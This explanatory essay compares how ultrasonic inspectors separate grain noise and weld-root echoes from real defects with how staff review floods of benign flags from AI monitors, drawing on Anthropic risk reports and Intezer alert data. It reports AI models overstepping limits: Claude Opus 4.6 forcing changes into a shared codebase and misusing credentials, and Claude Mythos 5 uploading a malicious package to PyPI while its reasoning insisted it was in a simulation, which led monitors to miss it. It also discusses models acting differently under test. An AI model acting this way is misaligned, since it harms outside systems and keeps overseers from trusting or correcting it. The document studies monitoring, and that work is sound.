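# Telling structural noise from defects in ultrasonic inspection, and reviewing floods of benign flags from AI monitors

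## What the inspector and the flag reviewer each have to decide

Ultrasonic testing finds cracks and other flaws inside solid material, most often metal, without damaging it. An inspector sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into the part and reads the echoes that come back. Floyd Firestone of the University of Michigan patented the first practical instrument in 1942, and inspectors now use later versions on welds, castings, pipework and aircraft parts. Metal without flaws also returns echoes, so much of the inspector's skill is in deciding which echoes matter.

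People who review alerts from AI monitors have a similar job. Companies that build AI systems run automated checks on what those systems read, write and do, and the checks raise an alert when something looks harmful. All but a few alerts have an innocent explanation. Inspectors have worked on their version of this problem for about eighty years, and reviewers of AI alerts have worked on theirs for only a few, so reviewers may be able to learn from inspectors.

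### Reading the echoes from a weld

Suppose a weld joins two steel plates, each 20 mm thick. The inspector spreads gel on the surface beside the weld, so that sound can pass into the steel, and slides a hand-held probe across it. A crystal in the probe turns an electrical pulse into a burst of ultrasound, typically at a few million cycles per second. A wedge under the crystal sends the burst through the plate toward the weld at an angle, say 60 degrees from the vertical. When an echo returns, the same crystal turns it into a voltage.

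The instrument plots that voltage as a line, with echo height on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. Inspectors call the plot A-scan. TWI's *Ultrasonic Examination Part 1*, a guide from a British welding research organisation, illustrates the test with three peaks: one where the sound enters the steel, one from the far face of the plate, and between them one from some reflector inside, such as a welding fault. (On a real weld a smooth far face sends much of a slanted beam onwards, and the echo at that range often comes from the underside of the weld itself.)

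The inspector works out a reflector's position from the time its echo takes to arrive. Evident's *3.5 Display Formats*, an instrument maker's tutorial, gives distance as velocity multiplied by time, and the inspector halves the result because the sound has gone out and back. The type of wave that an angled probe sends travels through steel at about 3,240 metres per second, so an echo that arrives after 18.5 microseconds has covered 60 mm, and the reflector is 30 mm from the probe along the beam. Its depth is 30 × cos 60°, or 15 mm, which puts it 5 mm above the bottom of the plate. Its distance ahead of the probe is 30 × sin 60°, or 26 mm.

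The trace does not show what that something is. Echo height is a poor guide on its own because it depends on the size of the reflector as seen from the probe. A long crack lying edge-on to the beam can return less sound than a small one that faces it. *Ultrasonic flaw detection*, from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, warns that size, distance and reflectivity interact in complex ways and that reading the display takes considerable skill.

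Sound reflects wherever it meets a change in the material. At a crack, steel meets air, so nearly all the sound that hits the crack face reflects. The weld root, the bead of metal at the bottom of the joint, also ends in air, so it reflects just as well even when the weld is good. An echo from the intended or tolerated shape of the part, such as the root, is called a geometric indication. Steel also consists of small crystals, or grains, and each boundary between them returns a faint echo. Where the grains are large, these echoes can add up to a peak. Echoes from the normal grain structure of healthy material are called structural noise.

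The root echo is the difficult one because cracks often start at the root. The strongest echo from such a crack comes from a point within a millimetre or two of where the root's own echo originates, so the two echoes are a microsecond or two apart on the trace.

### Indication, flaw, defect

Inspectors distinguish between indications, flaws and defects, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. An indication is any inspection signal that someone has to interpret, whatever its cause. A flaw is a real discontinuity in the material, harmful or not. A defect is a flaw that exceeds the acceptance limit, so the owner must repair the part, replace it or specifically justify keeping it.

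The root echo is an indication with no flaw behind it. A 3 mm sliver of slag inside the weld is a flaw but not a defect if the acceptance rules for that joint allow slivers up to 10 mm. The inspector is right that the slag is there, but the weld still passes.

These meanings follow the American standards body ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Nondestructive Examinations* (2022), under which a defect can also be "one or more flaws" whose combined size, shape or position breaks the limit. Several slivers that would each pass alone can therefore fail together. Usage elsewhere has been inconsistent. Quality Magazine's *Flaw Detection 101* notes that one professional society's glossary for ultrasonics defined a flaw as an unintended discontinuity, while its glossary for visual inspection defined it as a "rejectable anomaly". The magazine prefers to use the word only for discontinuities within the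 limit, which would mean that a defect is not a flaw. In this report, defects are a subset of flaws.

ASTM also splits the inspector's decision into two steps, interpretation and evaluation. In interpretation, the inspector determines what caused the indication and classifies it as false, nonrelevant or relevant. In evaluation, which applies only to relevant indications, the inspector accepts or rejects the part. By ASTM's definitions, a grain echo is false because no discontinuity caused it, and a root echo is nonrelevant because the change of shape is real but nobody would reject the weld for it. The two categories overlap, however, because ASTM also counts every false indication as nonrelevant. The order of the steps is useful because the inspector identifies what an indication is before judging whether it is big enough to worry about.

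### How a flag reaches a person

An AI monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alert, called a flag, when something looks harmful. It may read the user's request, the system's reply, the reasoning the system wrote before replying, or the commands it ran on a computer. It produces a verdict or a score, sometimes with a written explanation.

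Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one working example. The company's staff use its Claude models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands with limited supervision. For more than 90% of employees, a second Claude model checked at least a tenth of those edits and commands, each time reading the whole run up to and including that step. It produced around 10,000 flags a week. Another language model then filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and a separate tool summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

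Anthropic has since rebuilt the system, but it still narrows down the runs in stages before people read them. In a risk update of April 2026, Anthropic described two monitors that sampled different parts of its internal traffic, with people reading about 50 runs a week after the automated stages. For one monitor, the second stage discarded 95% of what the first had flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside analysis of the company's next report, gives the same weekly figure.

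In all of these arrangements the review comes after the event, but a monitor can also act immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Flags can also fail to reach a reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging for about 50,000 contractors, so flagged exchanges were never reviewed.

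The final reviewer records a disposition for each flag, which is a decision to dismiss it, watch for more of the same, investigate, or act. The actions Anthropic lists include undoing what the model did, searching for similar actions elsewhere, patching security or the monitor, and changing the training of later models.

The inspector's three words fit this work fairly well. If a user asks a coding agent to clear out old files and the monitor flags a mass deletion, that benign flag is an indication with no flaw behind it. Anthropic also reports minor misconduct that would count as flaws. On rare occasions, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to force changes into the main copy of a shared codebase, or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Most people would let the system stay in service while someone fixed these. A case that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 is serious enough to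 count as a defect. Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise with a misconfigured internet connection when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and fifteen outside systems installed the package.

Anthropic describes staff weighing "a variety of factors" and putting less effort into failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. Staff therefore separate the second kind from the third by judging severity, where an inspector would use an acceptance limit in millimetres.

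### Four ways a decision can turn out

Each decision by the inspector or the flag reviewer has one of four outcomes. A hit is reporting a crack that exists or escalating real misconduct. A miss is passing a cracked weld or letting real misconduct through. A false call is reporting a crack where there is only a weld root, or escalating a harmless run. A correct pass is passing a good weld or leaving a harmless run alone.

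Two ratios from these boxes recur throughout the subject. Probability of detection is the share of true cases that the inspection or monitor reported (hits divided by hits plus misses). Precision is the share of reports that were true (hits divided by hits plus false calls). A monitor can have a high probability of detection but low precision, especially when the base rate (the share of true cases among everything examined) is tiny. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases like the PyPI one, the first pass flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

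A real flaw counts as a true case even when it is tolerable. An inspector who reports the 3 mm sliver of slag has not made a false call, because the sliver exists; the weld passes at the next step. Likewise, a flag on a minor misuse of credentials is not benign, although the reviewer may decide only to keep watching. Counting tolerable flaws as noise makes the instrument look worse than it is and loses the record of small problems that may grow.

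Whether a case counts as a hit or a miss also depends on the stage at which it is scored. Anthropic describes two incidents in which a model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the pipeline as a whole missed them because its second stage, built to favour graver risks, surfaced neither. Human reviewers at the last stage can also make false dismissals, closing a correctly flagged case as benign. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A case can also be missed because nobody looked at it. Anthropic's first search for the internet incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth incident was in a batch outside them, like a crack in a stretch of weld that the probe never crossed.

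### The two jobs side by side

| | Weld inspection | AI flag review |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A peak on the trace | A flag from a monitor |
| Benign causes | Grain structure, weld root, other features of shape | Authorised actions that look harmful, test exercises, innocent talk of dangerous subjects |
| True fault | A crack or other flaw; a defect if it exceeds the acceptance limit | Harmful conduct by the system or its user, from minor to severe |
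| Confirming test | A second probe angle, or another method such as X-rays | Reading the full transcript, checking logs, re-running the system from the same point |
| Ground truth | Cutting the part open | Logs for what happened; no settled test for why |

The comparison is weakest in two places. The first is that a crack does not react to being inspected, though it may reflect little sound because it lies at a bad angle or is too tightly closed. An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, which Anthropic calls a key challenge for its own assessments. The company also withheld details of its monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its April update to keep them out of later models' training data.

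A system's reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any sign that the system meant it to. Throughout the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the transcript and found they would have missed the case, because that reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same investigation found no evidence that the model was trying to evade oversight.

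The second difference is that inspectors who disagree about an echo can have the weld sectioned, polish the cut face and look. This destroys the part, so it is done mostly on test pieces and failed components, but it means that inspectors in trials can be scored against a known answer. Logs provide a similar check on an AI system's actions, and nobody disputes that the package reached PyPI. Logs don't settle in the same way whether the model thought PyPI was a simulation, which affects how the company should respond.

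In July Anthropic largely accepted the model's stated belief and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers had re-run the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence, an experiment that has no counterpart in steel inspection. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers also examined the model's internal activations, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it.

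## Where benign signals come from

To discount an echo, an inspector needs some idea of what produced it. Many harmless echoes come from the shape of the part, and drawings help identify these because they show where features such as weld roots should be. Echoes from grains are harder to deal with because drawings don't show grains, and grains fill the whole part, so their echoes can appear at any depth.

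### Why grains scatter sound

Each grain is a crystal that is stiffer in some directions than in others, and neighbouring grains are oriented differently. A sound wave crossing from one grain into the next therefore meets a slight change in stiffness, and a little of the wave reflects there. According to *Multiple scattering theory for polycrystalline materials with strong grain anisotropy* (He, 2017), these boundaries weaken the beam and scatter part of its energy back to the probe as grain noise.

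How much a metal scatters depends partly on how uneven its crystals are. For cubic crystals, which make up most common engineering metals, He uses a relative anisotropy factor:

ε = |c₁₁ − c₁₂ − 2c₄₄| / c₁₁⁰

Here c₁₁, c₁₂ and c₄₄ describe a cubic crystal's resistance to stretching and shearing, and c₁₁⁰ is the stiffness of the metal as a whole that corresponds to c₁₁. A crystal that is equally stiff in every direction has a value of zero. He gives 0.10 for aluminium, 0.51 for iron and 0.70 for type 304 stainless steel. With grains of the same size, stainless steel will give a much noisier trace than aluminium.

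Grain size and frequency matter as well. A wave of height A₀ shrinks to A₀e^(−αx) after travelling a distance x, and the attenuation coefficient α sets how fast. Hudgell and Gray (1985), in *The ultrasonic inspection of austenitic materials*, reviewed the research for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Where the wavelength λ is more than 2π times the average grain diameter D, they give

α = K₁D³f⁴

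in which f is the frequency and K₁ depends on the metal's elastic properties. Physicists call this range the Rayleigh regime. Doubling the frequency multiplies the loss by 16, and doubling the grain diameter multiplies it by 8.

The relation stops working once the wavelength falls to 2πD or below. The loss then follows K₂Df², so doubling the frequency only quadruples it. When the wavelength is far smaller than the grains, the boundaries act like mirrors and the loss becomes K₃/D, whatever the frequency. For grains 0.1 mm across, the Rayleigh regime ends at roughly 10 MHz for compression waves, in which the metal moves along the line of travel, and 5 MHz for shear waves, in which it moves sideways. Inspectors of fine-grained steel usually work within the Rayleigh regime, but with grains above 0.5 mm they are usually beyond it. Calculations by He put the limit in the same place, but just beyond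 it the loss rises in a complicated way that no single power of the frequency describes, so K₂Df² is only a rough guide.

An inspector can reduce the noise from a part by switching to a lower frequency. This only helps up to a point, because the longer waves also reflect less from small flaws and make them harder to locate precisely. Hudgell and Gray cite experiments by Opperman and Crostack in which each depth range had its own best frequency.

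### How austenitic welds bend and split the beam

The formulas above assume roundish grains that point in random directions. Welds in austenitic steel, the family that includes most stainless grades, meet neither assumption. As the weld solidifies, its crystals grow into long columns along the direction in which heat escapes. Hudgell and Gray describe columns up to 20 mm long and typically 0.5 mm wide. Ordinary ferritic steel starts out the same way, but its atoms rearrange as it cools, which breaks up the columns. Austenitic steel keeps the same atomic arrangement as it cools to room temperature, so the columns survive.

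Because the columns line up, the whole weld is stiffer in some directions than in others. Sound energy in such material generally drifts to one side of the direction the wavefronts face, as a boat drifts in a current while its bow points straight ahead. Inspectors call this beam skewing. Compression waves tend to skew toward a line about 48 degrees from the columns. The shear waves that inspectors normally use can skew by as much as 30 degrees, about twice as far as compression waves.

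The apparent loss of sound in these welds varies with the angle between the beam and the columns because skewing narrows the beam at some angles and spreads it at others. Researchers knew of the loss by the 1960s and mainly suspected scattering, but in 1978 Tomlinson and colleagues, whose work Hudgell and Gray review, found the same variation in a single crystal, which has no grain boundaries. Scattering does not explain that pattern, though it still adds noise, especially when the beam crosses the columns.

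Skewing can make a harmless echo look like a flaw. In the 20 mm plate from the earlier example, an inspector who gets an echo from 30 mm along a beam, and believes the beam is at 60 degrees, plots the reflector 15 mm down, inside the weld. Thomson and Farley modelled an austenitic weld in which most of the energy from a 60-degree compression probe travelled at 48 degrees. At that angle the same echo comes from 30 × cos 48°, or 20 mm down, which is the weld root at the bottom of the plate. The same mistake can make a real crack appear where the inspector expects a root echo. Singh measured location errors of up to 12 mm with shear waves in extruded stainless pipe 33 mm thick, as the beam swung from 45 degrees at the outer surface to 19 degrees at the inner one.

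One remedy is to locate a reflector from two distances measured at different probe positions, instead of relying on the angle. Distances along the beam were fairly accurate in tests on 50 mm welds, even though the speed of compression waves varied with direction, from 5% above the normal value to 10% below it.

The beam can also split, because the columns point in different directions in different parts of a weld. For TWI's *Influencing Parameters for Ultrasonic Inspection of Austenitic Welds*, engineers made 18 specimens and used an underwater microphone to map the sound that came out of the far side. Even at the low frequency that guidance recommends, the beam split, and most of the energy went toward the root. An inspector may therefore be examining a region that has received hardly any sound, while the root, which already produces the most troublesome geometric indications, gets most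 of it. TWI also compared frequencies from 2 to 5 MHz and recommended different techniques for finding flaws and for sizing them.

### Why averaging leaves grain noise in place

Engineers often deal with a noisy measurement by repeating it and taking the average. Suppose the probe stays still and fires N times. The trace from shot i is

sᵢ(t) = F(t) + G(t) + nᵢ(t)

where F is the echo from a flaw, G is the sum of the grain echoes and nᵢ is random electronic noise. The electronic noise differs on every shot, so averaging shrinks it by a factor of √N. The grains have not moved, so G is the same every time and survives in full.

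Yeoh, Lan and Lowe (2026), in *A Reciprocity-Based Signal Compensation Framework for Ultrasonic Backscatter Measurements*, averaged 128 shots at each point on two titanium cubes, which should have cut the electronic noise about elevenfold. The grain echoes were still strong enough to chart against depth.

To reduce G, the inspector has to change something that affects grain echoes more than it affects the flaw's echo. G consists of many small waves that reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact path lengths. A small shift in the probe's position, frequency or angle alters how they combine, so a peak made of grain echoes can vanish. The echo from a single reflector of reasonable size changes much less. If the inspector averages M views that differ enough for the grain noise to be independent in each, G falls by a factor of up to √M, while F remains.

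Hudgell and Gray report an early test by Day on a weld between stainless steel and a nickel alloy. Combining scans at different beam angles improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 8 decibels, a factor of about 2.5. By the square-root rule, about six fully independent views would give the same improvement. Day still expected false calls, estimating a chance of about one in a thousand per scan of the weld that noise would exceed the signal from a shallow notch.

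Averaging across angles reduces the noise, but it also weakens the echo of a flaw that is visible from only one direction. A smooth, flat crack, for example, can reflect strongly at one angle and hardly at all at others, so the inspector should keep the separate scans as well as the average.

### Three methods for reducing it

Split-spectrum processing varies the frequency without changing the probe. A short pulse already contains a range of frequencies, so a computer can split one recorded trace into frequency bands, turn each band back into its own trace, scale the traces to a common height and average them. A flaw's echo appears at the same time in each band, while the grain peaks shift from band to band. Hudgell and Gray describe the version that Newhouse and colleagues published in 1980 as a large improvement but give no figure.

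The method is likely to be less reliable at depth. Metal removes high frequencies fastest, so by the time an echo returns from deep in a weld, the upper bands may contain little except noise. Scaling all the bands to the same height then gives those noisy bands as much weight as the others. Hudgell and Gray give a related warning about signal processing in general, that the mix of frequencies in a pulse changes with distance and anyone comparing frequencies has to allow for it.

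At any moment, the probe receives echoes from every grain in a slice of metal as wide as the beam and about half as thick as the pulse is long. Focusing the beam makes the slice narrower and shortening the pulse makes it thinner, so fewer grains contribute to the signal at once. In work that Hudgell and Gray review, the average grain noise grew with the square root of the pulse length. Inspectors used to focus the beam with paired crystals whose beams crossed at a fixed depth. Each pair covered a zone of 15 to 20 mm, so a 50 mm weld needed three probes.

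An array does the same job with many small elements, and the operator can move the focus by changing the delays between them. In the total focusing method, each element fires in turn while all of them record. For each point in the image, a computer calculates how long sound would take to travel from each element to that point and back to each of the others, then adds up the recordings at those times. Echoes from a reflector at that point add together, while echoes from elsewhere mostly don't. The elements lie in different directions from the point, so the sum also averages over angle.

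TWI used this method alongside conventional array scanning on its flawed weld specimens. Austenitic welds are difficult for it because the calculation requires the speed of sound, which varies with direction in these welds. If the speed differs by 5% between two 50 mm paths, their echoes are 2.5 mm out of step, which is most of a wavelength for compression waves at 2 MHz and enough to spoil the focus.

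Focusing also assumes that each echo bounced once. In coarse metal the sound can bounce from grain to grain several times before it returns, and these late arrivals look like echoes from deeper down. A filter for multiple scattering picks them out by geometry. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the positions of two elements along the array, and suppose one reflector lies at position X and depth R. For a path from the first element to the reflector and back to the second, the length is approximately

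2R + (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4R + (xᵢ + xⱼ − 2X)²/4R

Whatever X is, the last term is the same for all pairs of elements that share a midpoint, so their path lengths differ only by the middle term, which the computer can calculate in advance. Sound that bounced once produces this pattern across the array, but sound that entered the metal at one grain and left from another after several bounces does not. The filter keeps the part of the recordings that fits this pattern and discards the rest.

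*Detection and imaging in a random medium* (2009) tested an early form of the filter with 125 elements. The target's echo had to cross more than five scattering mean free paths (the average distance sound travels before it scatters), so less than 1% of its energy would have arrived unscattered. *A random matrix approach to detect defects in a strongly scattering polycrystal* (2014) applied the idea to metal with 64 elements. In ordinary images, a flaw was clear at a depth of 30 mm, barely visible at 50 mm and lost at 70 mm. In a comparison of images with and without the filter, two defects showed clearly once it was on. Grain echoes that scatter only once follow the same pattern as a flaw's echo, so they pass through the filter and the inspector still has to deal with ordinary grain noise.

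Sometimes it is better to make a weld that produces less noise. Hudgell and Gray describe a joint between two tubes in a British reactor's superheater. Engineers changed its shape and welding procedure so that the columnar grains would lie at 45 degrees and sound could follow the clearest path. The welding process also affects how much sound is lost. Among welds 50 mm thick, one made by metal inert gas welding lost 0.55 decibels per millimetre, too much for an inspector to reliably find a 3 mm drilled hole in its lower third. Two made by tungsten inert gas welding lost 0.09 and 0.2 decibels per millimetre.

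### When the noise is a warning

In titanium, the grain noise that this processing is meant to remove can be evidence of a weakness in the metal. Engine makers use the alloy Ti-6Al-4V for fan blades and compressor parts. Forging and heat treatment can leave it with macrozones, also called microtextured regions, which are clusters of grains with nearly the same crystal orientation.

A macrozone scatters sound somewhat like one very large grain. Yeoh, Lan and Lowe (2023), in *Investigation of the Influence of Macrozones in Titanium Alloys*, simulated 10 MHz waves, about 0.6 mm long, in metal with 0.02 mm grains, which are well inside the Rayleigh regime and scatter weakly. The simulated macrozones were between 0.1 and 1 mm across, and most of those sizes are outside that regime. Across 125 simulations, crystal orientation in the macrozones had the largest effect on how fast the beam faded,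 followed by macrozone size. Shape had no statistically significant effect.

Macrozones matter to engine owners because of cold dwell fatigue, in which titanium held under load at moderate temperatures cracks much earlier than engineers would expect. Yeoh and colleagues describe macrozones as a potential cause and say engineers still don't understand the process well enough to include it reliably in predictions of a part's life. In earlier work they cite, long, thin macrozones raised the stress at grain boundaries by about 10%.

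A macrozone contains no crack, and under the ASTM definitions an echo with no discontinuity behind it is a false indication. An inspector who dismisses a macrozone's echo has therefore classified it correctly, but may have discarded evidence that the part will crack sooner. I would not call that a missed defect, since nobody has shown that every macrozone shortens a part's life. But dismissing an echo as "structural noise" is safe only if the designers allowed for the structure that caused it.

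Macrozones are also difficult to detect by their noise. In their 2026 experiment, Yeoh and colleagues scanned each cube from opposite faces, so the sound crossed the same metal in reverse order. For one pair of faces, the noise near the surface differed by 4 decibels, and it faded almost a hundred times as fast from one side as from the other. The overall loss through the cube was nearly the same in both directions, so correcting for it did not make the two readings agree. They also suggest that long macrozones lined up with the beam can weaken it without sending back much noise, in which case a quiet trace would be poor evidence that the metal is free of them.

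Yeoh (2026), in *Identifiability Limits in Ultrasonic Microstructure Characterisation*, used simulated material to test how much one could learn from the measurements in principle. Different combinations of cluster size and crystal alignment gave almost the same reading on any single measure, and natural variation in the metal made them even harder to tell apart. Combining how much the beam weakened with how fast it travelled narrowed the possibilities.

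Macrozones can also hide an ordinary flaw. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) describes titanium in which banding produces quiet and noisy regions within the same part. In one ultrasonic image, the software marked two candidates, one from a flaw and one from banding, and both needed further analysis.

### Why AI monitors flag harmless things

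Benign flags from AI monitors have at least four causes: authorised testing, legitimate work that resembles misuse, harmful content that someone is only quoting or discussing, and monitor errors. A single flag can have more than one cause.

Testing can account for nearly all of an AI monitor's benign flags. The clearest published case is Anthropic's review of its biology safeguards, which covered the eleven months when contractors used the company's models with the blocking switched off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the period, about 133 million exchanges, for harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million exchanges.

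| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses | 378 | 32% |
| Everything else | 62 | 5% |

Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with content that could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

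That is reassuring about the 62, but the company judged the other 1,135 mostly by who had sent them. Even if none of the 30 sampled red-teaming transcripts was bad, up to about 36 of the 378 could be, at 95% confidence. Working as a red-teamer also didn't rule out bad intent. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its report that before April 2026 someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job.

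The gap came from a similar shortcut. The traffic carried what thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls an "internal use" flag, and this label for the traffic's origin took the place of a check on its contents.

Reviewers of cybersecurity flags have even better reason to be careful with the "test" label. In the search that found four models on the open internet, all four true cases came from authorised tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. A reviewer who closed every flag from a known exercise would have closed those four. It is useful to check whether the conduct stayed within what the test authorised, which can't be determined from a project label. Anthropic has published no breakdown by cause of the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass flagged,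 so nobody outside the company can say how many were tests.

Legitimate work is the main cause of benign alerts in the most detailed breakdown available, which comes from Intezer, a vendor of automated triage for security alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) sorts about 73,000 AI-related alerts, out of some 16.9 million alerts that the security teams of Intezer's customers received. By Intezer's count, 94.1% of the AI-related alerts were noise, 5.8% were genuine exposures and 0.02%, or roughly 15, were real attacks.

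The noise came largely from coding agents doing ordinary programming work. When one agent checked for a free port on its own machine and started a script, security software reported a possible "reverse shell", a connection that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts given a "critical" verdict. It misclassified an agent setting up its working environment as an intruder moving tools between machines. For the rules that fired most often on AI activity, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign.

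These numbers call for caution because Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that most alerts need no human review, and it sorted the alerts itself. The alerts also came from conventional security software, and few if any came from a monitor that reads an AI system's reasoning or conversations. The 0.02% doesn't measure how often AI misbehaves, because none of the confirmed attacks came from a customer's own agent. The real ones were fraudulent emails that used AI companies' names as bait. Fishbein also lists under real attacks an episode in which the coding tool Cursor, apparently while troubleshooting, copied a part of the computer's memory that can contain passwords. By the article's own definitions, that looks more like an exposure.

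The 5.8% matters more than its size suggests. Many of these exposures involved agents that users had started with permission checks switched off, so the agents acted without asking. The work was legitimate in every sample that Intezer examined, and these launches were the largest single source of false positives. The problem is similar to the one with titanium, where the harmless-looking source of the noise is also a condition in which real harm becomes more likely. A company that silences these alerts to save its analysts' time also loses its record of which machines are running agents without permission checks.

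A monitor may flag harmless quoted material because text about harm contains much the same words as text that helps to cause it. For example, a content moderator may paste in a threat to ask whether it breaks the rules, a historian may ask for a summary of a chemical attack, or a coding agent may open a file of known malicious commands to test a filter. Neither Anthropic's review nor Intezer's breakdown counts these cases separately, so their share of benign flags is unknown. I expect it to vary a great deal by product and to be high where the users are moderators, teachers or security researchers.

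In the last group, the monitor is wrong. Anthropic's genuine desktop application installer, which had a valid digital signature, triggered the alert "Ransomware Operations detected" at several of Intezer's customers. The rule had labeled ordinary installation steps as an attack. A monitor built on a language model can also misattribute an instruction or miss a permission given earlier in the conversation.

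Running the same monitor again on the same transcript is like firing the probe again from the same spot. It can remove random variation in the verdict, but if the monitor flagged the transcript for quoting a dangerous recipe, a second run will probably flag it too. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a flag is true. To learn more, the reviewer has to change something that could affect the verdict, such as the monitor's instructions, the model behind it or the evidence it reads.

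### How long the noise stays the same

Grain noise is irregular, but it follows physical laws. A model by He can estimate average grain size from scattering with an error of 10% or less. Edelmann, whose work Hudgell and Gray review, stresses making a reference block with a weld as close as possible to the real one and developing the inspection on that block. Even a close copy has limits. In 50 mm austenitic welds made by hand, small changes in the columnar grains altered the beam so much that inspectors could not draw a usable curve of echo height against distance. But the grains in a given weld don't move. Unless the equipment or its setup has changed, an inspector who returns a year later will find the same noise in the same places, so a new peak is a reason to look harder.

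Benign flags have no such fixed source. They depend on who is using the system, which tools it can reach and how the current model behaves, and a company can change all three in a month. At Intezer's customers, AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein attributes much of the noise to rules that predate coding agents. The published figures don't show how the mix of causes changed from month to month, but it probably did change, given how fast the volume grew.

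Companies can make some of this noise easier to recognise at its source, as the reactor engineers did with their weld. Fishbein suggests running agents in isolated environments, partly because analysts can then tell an agent's actions from its user's. A test could also come with a record of exactly what it authorises, which a reviewer could compare with what the system did. Even with both steps, benign flags would still change over time. An inspector can measure the grain noise on a reference block and set a recording level above it, but anyone who sets a level from last quarter's flags has to keep checking that new flags still resemble them.

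## Setting the level at which a signal must be looked at

An echo's height on the screen means little by itself, because the operator can double it by turning up the gain. Inspectors therefore compare each echo with one from a reflector of known size, and decide in advance how large an echo must be, relative to that one, before they have to investigate it. Developers of AI monitors similarly decide how suspicious a transcript must look before the monitor flags it. A lower level catches more true cases but also flags more harmless ones, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many.

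### Calibrating on a drilled hole

The known reflector is usually a hole or notch cut in a metal block. TWI's *Ultrasonic Examination Part 2* describes one of the two most common blocks for weld work, a piece of steel 300 mm long with two drilled holes and a notch. The best block would have the same grade and heat treatment as the part and contain real cracks and slag. Such blocks are expensive, so manufacturers tend to make them only for work such as nuclear vessels and critical offshore equipment.

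The same hole gives a weaker echo from farther away, because the beam spreads and the steel scatters some of the sound. To allow for this, the operator finds the echo from holes of one size at several distances, marks the top of each peak and joins the marks to form a line called the distance-amplitude curve.

Suppose the hole's echo fills 80% of the screen height at 30 mm and 40% at 90 mm. An echo that fills 24% is at 30% of the curve if it came from 30 mm and 60% if it came from 90 mm. For the same peak height, the reflector at 90 mm is therefore twice as strong relative to the hole as the one at 30 mm.

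Bridge inspectors in the United States make the same comparison in decibels. According to the National Academies, the inspector adjusts the gain until the unknown echo is as tall as the one from a 1.5 mm hole, then subtracts the gain used for the hole and an allowance for distance. If the gain is 38 decibels for the unknown echo and 40 for the hole, and the allowance is 4, the rating is 38 − 40 − 4, or −6. A negative rating means the reflector returned more sound than the hole, in this case twice as much.

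A curve is valid only for the equipment that produced it. *Ultrasonic Testing of Reactor Vessel Welds During Preservice and Inservice Examinations* (1981), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended checking the curve before and after each examination, at least weekly during long ones, and whenever anyone changed a probe, cable or other component. The engineering code had begun to allow a check at a single point, and the NRC objected that the instrument could then drift at other distances without anyone noticing. The guide also warned against drawing the curve with a probe held still in the best position and then scanning with a moving one. A moving probe rarely gets the strongest echo, so real flaws would look smaller than they should.

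### Separate levels for looking and for rejecting

The international standard ISO 11666, as TWI summarises it, defines four levels for judging an echo by its height. The reference level is the curve itself. The inspector can ignore an echo below the evaluation level but must examine the reflector more closely if the echo exceeds it. If the echo exceeds the recording level, the inspector must record the reflector's size and position, and if it exceeds the acceptance level, the inspector must reject the reflector.

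Some procedures merge the second and third of these into one recording level, above which inspectors must record and evaluate an indication. The NRC set this level at 20% of the curve for reactor vessels. It chose such a low level because a large flat crack at a bad angle may send so little sound back to the probe that its echo never reaches 50%. A weak echo therefore counted as significant if it persisted while the probe moved more than an inch plus an allowance for the width of the beam. Inspectors did not have to record an echo once they had shown it came from the shape of the part.

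Acceptance levels are higher. Under a technical publication from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, certain welds fail if an indication is above the curve, or if it is above 50% of the curve and longer than a set limit. If a procedure combined this acceptance rule with the NRC's recording rule, the echo at 30% of the curve would need an explanation but would not fail the part, and the echo at 60% would fail it only if the reflector was too long.

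The gap between the levels is useful because mistakes at the lower one do less harm. If the owner lowers the recording level, inspectors spend more time on harmless echoes, but they scrap more good parts only if they also evaluate those echoes wrongly.

### How far noise lets the level fall

Noise limits how low the recording level can go. Inspectors describe the problem with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the height of a suspected flaw's echo with that of the noise around it. There are several versions. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* uses

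SNR = (peak signal − average noise) / (peak noise − average noise)

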